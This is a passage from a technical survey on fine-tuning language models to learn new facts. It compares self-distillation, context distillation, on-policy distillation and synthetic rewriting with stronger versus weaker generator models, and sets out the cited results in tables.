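Training a model to memorize facts can make it worse at using those facts when they appear in the prompt. After training on reference answers, Qwen3-1.7B recalled 99% of the facts from memory but answered only 9% of the questions correctly when the prompt contained the relevant fact along with 50 other statements.

The problem appeared in bigger models with a larger set of 175 invented entities. Training on reference answers lowered Qwen3-4B's score with supplied facts from 97.9% to 36.8%, while training on the model's own rewording left the score at 98.7%. Qwen3-8B fell from 99.6% to 71.4% with reference answers and to 94.9% with its own rewording. More mixing did not always help, and the 8B model scored 65.3% with λ at 0.5. For an assistant that stores some facts and looks up others, a lower score with supplied facts matters more than a lower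 score in mathematics.

Familiar wording can also slow learning. *MIXSD* includes a test of Qwen3-4B on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult questions about the real world. After one pass through the questions, the model recalled 18.8% of the answers when trained on reference answers and 10.5% when trained on mixed text (λ = 0.3). Its average scores on other tests were 26.6% and 76.2%, respectively. Further passes might have narrowed the gap in recall.

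### A copy of the model that has read the article

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used a stronger model's text in their baseline. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, which Qwen2.5-7B could not have known about. One copy of Qwen trained on GPT-5's pairs in the ordinary way. Another learned by self-distillation, in which a copy of the same model acts as the teacher:

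1. The trained model sees only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the question, the article, GPT-5's answer and the trained model's text so far. For each position in that text, it gives a probability to every possible next token.
3. Training moves the trained model's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the trained model's, so the teacher improves too.

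This kind of training is on-policy because the text comes from the current version of the model being trained. The table shows the percentage of direct questions that each model answered with every detail correct, and its accuracy on indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the articles as plain text | 9 | 7 |
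| Trained on GPT-5's pairs | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Untuned, with the right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation did better than the ordinary baseline, but its teacher had the article as well as GPT-5's answer. Accuracy on direct questions fell to 75% when the teacher had only the article, and was lower still when it had only the answer. Self-distillation therefore scored below the baseline's 80% when both used the same information. The gain may come more from the extra source text than from familiar wording.

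Shenfeld and colleagues measured lost abilities only after teaching the model skills. GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations for one of these skills, answering chemistry questions, so the baseline there was distillation in the usual sense.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Chemistry | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 32.1 | 47.9 | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| Trained on GPT-4o's answers | 66.2 | 36.8 | 64.6 | 35.3 |
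| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 46.5 | 70.7 | 66.8 |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Distillation lowered the model's TruthfulQA score by 11 points and its MMLU score by 7, while self-distillation lowered each by about one point. These results are better evidence than those on invented facts that training on a stronger model's text can make a model less accurate on unrelated subjects. However, they come from only one training task, and the self-distilled model also benefited from GPT-4o's answers, which were in its teacher's prompt.

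Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long. It also needs a model that can make good use of an example in its prompt. On chemistry, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-parameter one did seven points better. The trained model also sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text" when it had no text, because it had learned the phrase from a teacher that did. In closed-book answering, this would falsely suggest that the model had a source. Excluding the first few tokens from the training loss mostly fixed the problem.

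### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to predict without a document what it would have predicted with one. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, apply it to a document's own sentences, so the model doesn't have to write anything. A frozen copy of the model reads the earlier part of the document, and the trained model does not. The loss compares their predictions for the next sentence:

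L = KL( P_frozen(sentence | earlier sentences) ‖ P_trained(sentence) )

Suppose an article states that Ana Orrel has become mayor, and a later sentence begins "Mayor Orrel". After "Mayor", the frozen copy gives "Orrel" a high probability because the earlier sentence is in its context. The trained model does not have that sentence in its context, so it can match this probability only by storing the fact. Where the earlier sentences make no difference, the two models' predictions already match, so training changes little.

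The following results are for Qwen2.5-7B after training on 5,000 synthetic news stories about changes in the world. Padmanabhan and colleagues chose a learning rate (the size of each training step) that limited forgetting, except in the second and third rows, where the rate was the best one for learning the news.

| Training | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
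| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Original stories | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| The model's own rewording of the stories | 42.9 | 63.9 | 28.3 | 71.3 |
| Original stories, rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Context distillation, rate chosen to limit forgetting | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

The third row counts against the idea that familiar wording prevents forgetting. The model reworded every story itself and lost about as much as it did with the originals. Qwen3-8B's score for following instructions fell further with its own rewording, from 85.5% to 49.9%, than with the original stories, which lowered it to 75.5%. Most of the damage was to abilities that developers add after the original training, when they turn a model that continues text into an assistant. Training on thousands of news stories, even in the model's own words, may pull an assistant back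 towards continuing text.

Changing the learning rate but not the text prevented most of the loss. Context distillation's remaining advantage was that the model learned more of the new facts, 44.2% compared with 36.3%.

### Letting a stronger model score the trained model's text

On-policy distillation is a middle course between self-training and distillation. The trained model writes an answer in its own words, and a stronger model scores every token of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) uses the score

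ln q − ln p

where p is the probability that the trained model gave to the token it wrote, and q is the stronger model's probability for the same token. If the trained model writes "Menu" with p = 0.6 and the stronger model gives it q = 0.05, the score is −2.5, and training makes "Menu" less likely. Averaged over the trained model's text, this reduces the "reverse" divergence KL(p ‖ q).

The lab applied the method to an assistant for its own company. It first trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents, then tried to restore the abilities that training had damaged.

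| Qwen3-8B | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The scorer in the last step was the original Qwen3-8B, which had never seen the documents, so the rise from 36% to 41% can't come from knowledge the scorer passed on. Perhaps the trained model became better at expressing facts it had already stored.

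Thinking Machines Lab found that training Qwen3-8B on its own chat answers preserved its chat abilities better than training it on answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. This favours self-training for conversation, but it is not evidence about factual accuracy. Using a model's own text does not fully prevent losses either, since Qwen3-32B's score for following instructions fell when the lab fine-tuned it on its own outputs. Training changes the weights from the first step, so the model soon differs from the version that wrote the text.

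### Why on-policy distillation passes on few facts

A stronger model can teach a fact this way only if the trained model's own output gives it a chance to. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested this with facts that can't be worked out by reasoning. Each fact was a table assigning a random digit to every pair of digits. They taught four models 20 tables, then trained three teachers from each model. One learned five more tables, another learned a new way to combine results from the original 20, and the third learned both.

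After on-policy distillation, the trained models averaged 79.1% on unseen problems that needed the new skill, compared with 0.7% when the teacher had nothing new to teach. On single questions about the new tables, they averaged 13.1%, and the best of the four reached 33%. On problems in which every step needed a new table, they averaged 0.5%. A test on real material gave a similar result. Scores rose by 6.5 points in competition mathematics but did not improve on questions about recent facts.

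The mathematics of reverse KL explains much of this. Let p and q be the trained model's and the teacher's probabilities for one token, and let D be the reverse divergence over all tokens at that position. The push on the token's score is

p × (ln(q/p) + D) for reverse KL, and

q − p for forward KL, which is KL(q ‖ p).

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.98 to the right digit and 0.01 to each of two wrong ones, while the trained model assigns them 0.001, 0.5 and 0.499. The gradient that raises the right digit's logit is 0.98 with forward KL and 0.011 with reverse KL, about 90 times smaller. The reverse KL gradient is smaller because it is multiplied by the trained model's probability for the right digit, which is close to zero when the model doesn't know the fact.

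When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, the models learned many more of the facts, whether the trained model or the teacher wrote the text. This helps reconcile their result with that of Shenfeld and colleagues, who also trained a model on its own text and taught it new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with reverse KL but used forward KL because they found it worked better.

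Models also have difficulty learning longer facts from text they write themselves. In an example from *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026), the correct code is ABCD, but the trained model writes X first. Everything the teacher scores after that follows X, so the model gets no practice writing B after A and has to learn the code one symbol at a time from the front. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) reports the same problem with facts from Wikipedia. When the trained model wrote the text, the teacher's signal was strong for the first few tokens and then dropped, but when the informed copy wrote it, the signal stayed strong throughout. The model learned the facts with much less computation when it trained on the informed copy's text.

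The gains in reasoning don't seem to come from the teacher's knowledge of the answers either. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), on-policy distillation worked about as well on problems the teacher got wrong as on those it got right. The method may be good at teaching a model how to work through a problem, but a developer who wants a model to learn a stronger model's facts would do better to train it on text that states them.

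### Learning more or forgetting less

Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, used 1,200 training runs to test separately the choices that earlier studies had combined. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Ministral 3 3B on five tasks, including chemistry questions and arithmetic in base nine. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers produced the largest gain on most tasks, but on those tasks it lowered scores on general tests by 3 to 21 points more than the best self-distillation did. Most versions of self-distillation caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning at the same level of learning.

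They also compared training on text the model wrote with the reference answer in its prompt and text it wrote without it. On tasks that contradicted what the model already did, text written with the answer increased learning by a median of 8 points, while the typical difference in forgetting was under one point. Giving the model the answer before it writes therefore seems to let developers include facts that would otherwise be missing from its text, with little or no extra forgetting. However, these tasks taught skills and rules, and the results may differ for facts.

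*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) offers a theory of why self-distillation causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. The theory treats reasoning as a path through a network of steps. A hint changes the teacher's predictions only at the few steps it concerns, so training leaves the other steps unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning reinforces every step of the example, including those the model could already take in several ways. The theory assumes that the original model can already complete the easy steps.

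Self-distillation can still harm reasoning. In *MIXSD*, an on-policy version taught Qwen3-4B all the invented facts but cut its score on competition mathematics from 62.9% to 15.0%. Training on the model's own rewording left that score at 44.4%. With Qwen3-1.7B, the on-policy version reduced the average on the other tests to 5.1%, lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. In *iSDFT*, Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026) try to limit such damage by moving the model only part of the way towards its informed copy and keeping it close to the original. Their method kept 73% of scores on old tests within half a point of the untuned model's, compared with 52% for the best competing method.

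The model may also not need to write its own training text. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) combines fine-tuning on outside text with merging model weights. This method beat on-policy self-distillation on both new and old tasks, including one that taught new facts. If that result holds more widely, developers could choose the text that teaches the facts best and deal with forgetting afterwards.

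## Teaching new facts from documents: whether a stronger writer helps

A company that wants its assistant to answer questions about recent news from memory can have a language model rewrite each article many times, then fine-tune the assistant on the rewrites. Because the articles supply the facts, the assistant may read and write well enough to produce the rewrites itself. The few direct comparisons mostly support this for documents that are easy to read. When a stronger model did produce better training text, the task often required more than rewording.

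### Why one reading teaches little

Training a model on a document's own text does little to help it answer questions about the document. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on short passages from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. Without the passage in the prompt, the model answered 32.7% of the questions about it correctly before training and 33.5% after. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, reports that Llama 3 8B did worse on questions about 265 stories and articles after training on their text.

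This is probably because the training ties each fact to the words that come before it. For example, an invented news item might read, "After engineers replaced the bridge at Oster, the Tarn Valley line reopened in May." Training makes "May" more probable after exactly these words. The question "When did the Tarn Valley line reopen?" uses different words, and the model may not connect them with the answer. A model that has learned "A is B" also often can't give A when asked about B, a failure known as the reversal curse. Restating the item in several ways trains the model to produce the same facts after different words.

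| Training text | Question it prepares the model for |
|---|---|
| The Tarn Valley line reopened in May. | When did the Tarn Valley line reopen? |
| In May, trains returned to the Tarn Valley line. | Which line reopened in May? |
| The bridge at Oster carries the Tarn Valley line. | Which line crosses the bridge at Oster? |
| The line had closed so that engineers could replace a bridge. | Why did the Tarn Valley line close? |

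A careful reader could get all four statements from the original sentence, but the last two take a small inference that a generator with poor reading comprehension might miss.

In *KItCAT* (2026), a model's error on held-out text reached its lowest point within seven passes through the original documents and then rose sharply, while adding paraphrases kept improving the results. Paraphrases may therefore help partly by stopping the model from relying on exact wording. *KItCAT* proposes a way to do this without generating paraphrases. The method corrupts some of the text that the model reads, for instance by masking tokens, and still trains the model to predict the correct next token. A model trained this way on the original documents alone scored 26.8 on questions about them, compared with 22.4 after ordinary training on rephrased text nine times the size of the originals. Because the method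 uses no generated text, a stronger writer's knowledge can't explain the gain.

### SEAL: rewarding text that teaches

Zweiger and colleagues went further than asking a model to restate a passage. Their method, SEAL, trains the model to write text that is useful for learning. One round works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes five different lists of its implications.
2. For each list, the software fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on that list.
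3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy, averaged over three training runs, is the reward for the list.
4. After 50 passages, the software keeps the best list for each and fine-tunes the model to write lists like these.

In symbols, the method looks for the weights θ that maximise

E[ accuracy(θ′) ], where θ′ = θ after fine-tuning on text that θ wrote.

The model gets a reward only for what a copy of it can answer after fine-tuning, not for sounding fluent or complete. This takes a lot of compute because each round needs 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 short fine-tuning runs, which took about six hours on two H100 processors.

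After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues compared the resulting text with lists from the original Qwen2.5-7B and from GPT-4.1, using the same prompt for all three. They tested closed-book accuracy on 974 questions about 200 new passages. In one setting, a separate copy of the model learned each passage. In the other, a single model learned all 200, using five lists per passage.

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
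|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and original Qwen's lists | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's lists | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's lists | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With one passage at a time, GPT-4.1 was clearly a better writer than the original Qwen, by 6.6 points. SEAL led GPT-4.1 by only 0.7 points. The standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, so SEAL and GPT-4.1 were effectively tied.

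When the model was trained on 200 passages together, the original Qwen's lists did slightly better than GPT-4.1's, but the 1.6-point difference is also small enough to be chance. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 grew to 4.4 points, about two standard errors. Zweiger and colleagues describe the ranking in the two settings as similar, but GPT-4.1 and the original Qwen swap places. Perhaps GPT-4.1's five lists for a passage resembled one another more than Qwen's did, so the model learned less from the extra four. Nobody has tested this, and *SPA* (2026) found that five texts per passage were too few.

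SEAL's result is good evidence that a small model can learn to write text as useful as GPT-4.1's when GPT-4.1 is simply prompted, but weaker evidence that the small model is the better writer. Qwen's rewards came from SQuAD questions, so it had practice writing text that prepares a model for that kind of question, while GPT-4.1 had none. Zweiger and colleagues point out that the same loop could train a separate teacher model. A fair comparison would train both writers with rewards or neither. When neither was trained this way, GPT-4.1's text did better in one setting and tied in the other.

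The prompt also made a large difference. The next table shows accuracy with one passage at a time when Qwen wrote the text with each of five prompts.

| Instruction to Qwen | Before reward training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in a few different ways | 49.4% | 55.6% |
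| Turn the passage into questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

Asking the original Qwen to rewrite the passage gave 49.4%, higher than GPT-4.1's 46.3% and SEAL's main result of 47.0%. Changing Qwen's instruction raised the score by 9.7 points, compared with 6.6 points from switching the writer to GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 might have improved as much with the rewrite prompt, but Zweiger and colleagues didn't test this.

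Part of SEAL's gain may come from writing longer texts. In a later rerun, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the average list of implications grew from 2,230 to 2,566 characters over two rounds. But length can't explain the whole gain. Texts from the rewriting prompt shrank from 2,409 to 1,799 characters in the same rerun, yet rewards had improved that prompt's results by six points in the original study.

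### EntiGraph with a weaker generator

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) used much longer documents than SEAL, whose passages are about a paragraph long, and far more synthetic text. In its method, EntiGraph, the generator lists the people, places, things and ideas in an article, then writes about how they relate to one another there. An article with 30 such entities has 435 pairs, so the method can produce a great deal of text without repetition. GPT-4-Turbo generated 455 million tokens from 1.3 million tokens of stories and journalism.

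Training Llama 3 8B on this text raised its closed-book accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions from 39.5% to 56.2%. Each doubling of the amount of text added about the same number of points. Plain rephrasing with three fixed prompts improved accuracy more slowly.

A simple calculation shows why returns diminish. If an article has M relations and each new text covers one of them at random, the expected share covered after n texts is

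1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ.

With 435 relations, the first 435 texts cover about 63% of them, and another 435 bring the total to 86%. Yang's fuller model combines many such curves, which rise at different speeds. It predicts fast growth at first, then a long stretch in which accuracy grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, and finally a plateau. Yang's model contains no outside knowledge. If an article links A with B and, elsewhere, B with C, the generator only has to state how A relates to C.

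Still, GPT-4-Turbo could have been passing on its own knowledge. It answered 51.3% of the questions without seeing the articles, well above Llama's 39.5%. Yang tested this by replacing GPT-4-Turbo with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model close in ability to the one being trained, and generating 334 million tokens.

Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of the amount of text, at the same slope and with no sign of levelling off, but the whole curve was lower. The published scores put a limit on the gap. With the weaker generator's 334 million tokens, the trained model did better than GPT-4-Turbo's own 51.3%. With GPT-4-Turbo's full 455 million tokens, it reached 56.2%. At equal amounts of text, the gap at that point should therefore be less than 4.9 points. The weaker generator also delivered at least

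(51.3 − 39.5) / (56.2 − 39.5) ≈ 71%

of the stronger one's total improvement, with about a quarter less text.

If each doubling of the text adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy whoever writes it, a weaker generator can catch up by writing more. For example, if a doubling adds 2 points and the weaker generator is 4 points behind, it needs two extra doublings, or four times as much text, to reach the same accuracy. This works only while accuracy keeps rising with more text, and nobody knows whether it would level off at the same value for both generators.

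This is strong evidence that the gains did not come mainly from knowledge passed on from GPT-4-Turbo. If they had, a generator with hardly more knowledge than the trained model would have produced little improvement. The gap between the curves does suggest that something about the stronger generator helped, which could equally be outside knowledge or a better interpretation of the stories. Better interpretation could help because some test questions ask for it, such as what an author thinks of something, and about half of the sentences sampled from GPT-4-Turbo's text were interpretations rather than plain facts.

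Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is also a later, instruction-tuned relative of the trained model, so the test only approximates self-training. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) cites a self-training experiment by Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto, in which training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own rephrasings of a limited set of documents improved its results on a factual task.

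### News that the writer could not have known

Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, also had a model, the chat version of Llama-2-7B, write its own training text. Llama's original training data ended in September 2022, so they chose 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 about events it couldn't have known. GPT-4o may have seen these events in training, which should give it an advantage as the writer if knowing the subject helps.

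Each model rewrote the articles in two ways. The first was a paraphrase of about the same length. The second used four prompts to produce versions in very simple language, clear encyclopedic prose, terse and difficult prose, and question-and-answer form. Copies of Llama-2 then trained on the original articles together with the new versions. In the main experiments, accuracy rose steadily as the number of versions per article increased from 1 to 40. With all four prompts, accuracy came close to what the untuned model achieved when a search system added the best-matching article to its prompt.

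The comparison between writers had no consistent winner.

| Instructions | Whose text gave higher accuracy |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | No clear difference |
| All four prompts | GPT-4o's |
| The three rewriting prompts, without questions and answers | Llama-2's |
| Questions and answers only | GPT-4o's |

GPT-4o had an advantage only when it wrote questions and answers, and it had also written the 468 test questions. Its training questions may have resembled the test questions, as Abonizio and colleagues warn, or it may be better at choosing what to ask about an article. Both explanations fit the finding that dropping the question-and-answer prompt lowered accuracy a lot with GPT-4o's text and less with Llama-2's. Test questions written by people or a third model would help separate the two explanations.

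The tie on paraphrases is easier to interpret, because that prompt doesn't produce questions. But the test has only 468 questions. With accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference between two models is about ±6 points if the answers are treated as independent, so GPT-4o's paraphrases could be several points better or worse without the experiment detecting it. A very large advantage seems unlikely, even though GPT-4o is far more capable than Llama-2-7B.

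### Generator size in pretraining

More systematic evidence on generators comes from experiments in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. Developers now often have one model rewrite web pages as training text for another. Experiments on this practice use billions of tokens and can vary the generator while keeping the documents and prompts the same. However, they measure the trained model's general ability, not whether it can recall a given document.

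Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of web text and rewritten web text in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, which introduced the BeyondWeb method. The average score on 14 benchmarks was 45.5% without any rewritten text. It rose to 47.3% when a 1-billion-parameter Llama did the rewriting, 48.8% with a 3-billion-parameter one and 49.2% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Most of the gain from using a larger rewriter therefore came between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

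They also compared four generators from different developers and found that the better models on general benchmarks weren't the better writers.

| Generator | Its own benchmark score | Score of the model trained on its text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.6% | 49.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.0% | 48.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 66.6% | 49.5% |

Four generators are too few to establish a trend, but the scores in the last column are all within a point of one another, which is the useful result for a developer choosing a writer.

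Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested a wider range of sizes. They had Llama-3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same web pages, then trained about 200 small models on mixtures of the rewritten pages and ordinary web text. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model gave consistently better results than text from the 3-billion model. Text from the 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion model's when the prompt asked for questions and answers, and consistently worse when the prompt asked for clear, well-written prose. They measured the logarithm of perplexity on held-out text, so a worse result doesn't necessarily mean more false statements.

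In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), the gains from a larger generator stopped at an even smaller size, about 1 billion parameters. The generators were Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In one comparison, text from the 1-billion-parameter model gave a score of 15.31, and text from the 27-billion-parameter model gave 14.76. The gains levelled off at about the same generator size for trained models of 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters.

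All three studies found that a generator can be too small and that extra size soon stops helping, but they put the minimum at roughly 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Parameter count is a crude measure of writing ability, since newer small models are often better than older large ones. The studies also used different prompts and measures of success. A developer can't infer a safe minimum size from these results, especially for a different kind of document.

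*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* found that rewritten pretraining text improved loss more when the trained model was five times larger and the generator stayed the same. If the text helped mainly through distillation, because the generator knew more than the trained model, the larger model should have benefited less. A larger model may be better at using varied text, regardless of how much more the generator knows.

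### Reading skill or knowledge?

These results fit the idea that rewriting mostly takes reading skill, so once a generator can understand the documents and follow the instructions, knowing more about the world helps little. Llama-2's paraphrases of unfamiliar news were about as useful as GPT-4o's, and a generator with 8 billion parameters produced most of EntiGraph's gains.

If the same idea is right, a stronger generator should help more when the writing task is harder. The evidence is patchy but supports this. Abonizio and colleagues found no clear difference on paraphrases, which stay close to the source. GPT-4.1's 6.6-point lead over the original Qwen came on a prompt for implications, where the writer has to work out what follows from a passage. The two studies used different models and documents, so the comparison is only suggestive. Giving GPT-4.1 the rewriting prompt that worked so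 well for Qwen would be a direct test. If reading skill is what matters, GPT-4.1's lead should shrink.

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) describes SYNAPSE, a method that uses a stronger model's text to teach new facts to smaller models. When the open model OLMo-3-32B replaced GPT-4.1 as the writer, accuracy fell most on questions that need a single fact and on questions that combine several. Accuracy on questions about causes stayed high, and overall results still mostly beat the best competing method. The weaker writer may have drawn fewer connections between facts, which would explain the loss on questions that combine them. The loss on single facts is harder to explain, since stating one fact clearly should be easy for a model of that size. OLMo-3-32B is also far larger than the minimum sizes found in pretraining, so those minimums may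 be too low for teaching specific facts.

Most of the direct comparisons used documents that a small model can read fairly easily. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD partly because Qwen can understand its passages when they are in the prompt. News articles and magazine stories may be long, but a general reader can follow them. Yang also tried EntiGraph on 15 transcripts of technical lectures, where it raised accuracy from 48.3% to 53.9%, but tested a weaker generator only on the stories and articles.

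A small writer is most likely to fail on hard technical sources. Suppose a report on a drug trial gives a hazard ratio of 0.80 for death, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.03. A capable writer would write that the trial did not establish a benefit, because the interval includes 1, but a weak one might write that the drug cut deaths by 20%. If the weak writer then restates the report forty times, the trained model may see the wrong conclusion forty times and the interval only once. Generating more text helped the weaker writer catch up on ordinary articles, but here it would make the error harder to correct.

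Understanding a document can also require background knowledge, especially if it is a technical paper. As Abonizio and colleagues point out, a news article may name the main people in a continuing story without saying who they are, because the writer assumes that readers have followed the events. A generator that can supply their roles can connect the article with earlier ones. But those roles come from its memory, so checking the article alone can't confirm them.

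Before paying for a stronger writer, a developer could put some of the documents in the smaller model's prompt and ask it questions that require inference as well as lookup. The model is unlikely to write good training text about the documents if it answers badly. If it answers well, it can probably restate them accurately, though it may still leave out facts the questions didn't cover.

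## What each generator leaves out and gets wrong

A generator can accurately restate every fact it uses and still leave out most of what users will ask about. Coverage has three parts, which the television assistant illustrates. Coverage of facts is the share of the manual's relevant facts that appear in the training answers. Coverage of question types is the share of customers' question types that the data includes. For example, a data set made up of "How do I ...?" questions gives no practice with "Why is the picture so dark?" Coverage of abstention is the share of situations calling for "I don't know", such as a question about the return policy, that the data includes.

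Text that a stronger model generates without sources usually covers more facts, but it may also contain more false claims. Whether the extra coverage is worth any extra errors depends largely on how much the trained model has already learned.

### Counting what each generator adds

Suppose 1,000 facts matter for a subject. The smaller model, writing from memory, covers 400 of them with 95% accuracy. The stronger model covers 700 with 90% accuracy.

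| | Smaller model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stated | 400 | 700 |
| Stated correctly | 380 | 630 |
| Stated wrongly | 20 | 70 |
| Left out | 600 | 300 |

The stronger model's text has 250 more true statements than the smaller model's, and 50 more false ones. If the smaller model is trained on its own text, the 380 true statements add no new facts, because it could already produce them. The 20 false ones aren't new either, but training may make the model repeat them more often.

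Let K be the number of the stronger model's 630 true statements that the trained model already knew. K can exceed 380, because a model often knows facts that it leaves out of a given answer. In the worst case, all 70 false statements are new to the trained model.

| Already known (K) | New true facts | New true facts per new false one |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | 250 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 130 | 1.9 |
| 560 | 70 | 1.0 |
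| 600 | 30 | 0.4 |

If a false statement does λ times as much harm as a true one does good, the stronger model's text is better when 630 − K is greater than 70λ. At K = 500, λ must be below about 1.9. The stronger model is therefore most useful on subjects the trained model knows little about, because on familiar subjects it mostly repeats known facts and adds its own mistakes.

The calculation assumes that the trained model learns everything in its data. Gekhman and colleagues found that a short fine-tuning run teaches a model few facts it didn't already know, so both the gain and the harm would be smaller than calculated.

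### Why a model's own text adds no knowledge

Without a document or a check, a model's own answers give it nothing to learn on average. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, show this in one line:

Σ p(y) ∇ ln p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

Here p(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, and ∇ ln p(y) is the push that training on y gives to the weights. Each push makes its own answer more likely. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the pushes cancel out when each is weighted by the probability of its answer.

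Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened, and it answers 1931 in 70% of attempts and 1932, the right year, in 30%. Training it on all of its answers would change little, because they contain the two years in about the same proportions the model already produces. If a checker removes the wrong answers, training on the rest teaches the model 1932. The new information comes from the checker, but this works only if the model sometimes gives the right year, since otherwise there would be no answers left to train on.

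Real training differs from this ideal case. Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it twice on each answer, and repeated the process for five rounds. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it became more confident. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers to trust, because accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% among the fifth of answers it was surest of. Most of the increase in confidence came from training on each answer twice, and the rest from a sampling setting that excluded unlikely words.

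Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar limit in programming. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved a lot when Meta trained them on a larger model's output. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, did not improve when trained on its own output and sometimes got worse. Meta then ran the generated programs and had the model revise those that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but right after revision. These results are about code, but running a program supplies outside information, much as checking a fact against a document does.

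Self-training can still bring out abilities that a model seldom uses. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-0.5B write 5 million tokens of text without a prompt, then trained it on that text. The model improved at reasoning and programming and, at least for a time, at mathematics. Training on the same amount of ordinary text from a public collection brought no such gains in mathematics or programming. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, the tests closest to factual accuracy, the two kinds of text gave about the same results.

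Text from larger Qwen models helped less than the model's own text, and text from a small Llama model helped least. Perplexity doesn't explain this ranking. At one sampling setting, Qwen's average negative log-likelihood per token was almost the same on its own text (9.10) as on Llama's (9.01), yet only its own text improved its reasoning. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that a model learns best from text whose structure suits what it has already learned, but they didn't measure this directly.

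### Rare subjects disappear first

If a fact makes up a share π of what a generator writes, the probability that n statements leave it out is

(1 − π)ⁿ.

Among 1,000 statements, a fact that accounts for one statement in a hundred will almost certainly appear, but one that accounts for one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being left out. A model that learns only from those statements can't pass the missing fact on, so repeated rounds lose rare facts first. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also describes performance on rare names and subjects deteriorating early.

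Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss using 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities. The training text mentioned the best-known 200 people hundreds of times and the most obscure 1,000 about once each. In each of ten rounds, a small model, OPT-125m, trained on a mixture of fresh text about these people and text written by the previous round's model. The table shows how often OPT-125m named the right city, averaged over the later rounds.

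| Fresh text in the mixture | Each round starts from the original weights | Each round continues from the last weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 81% |

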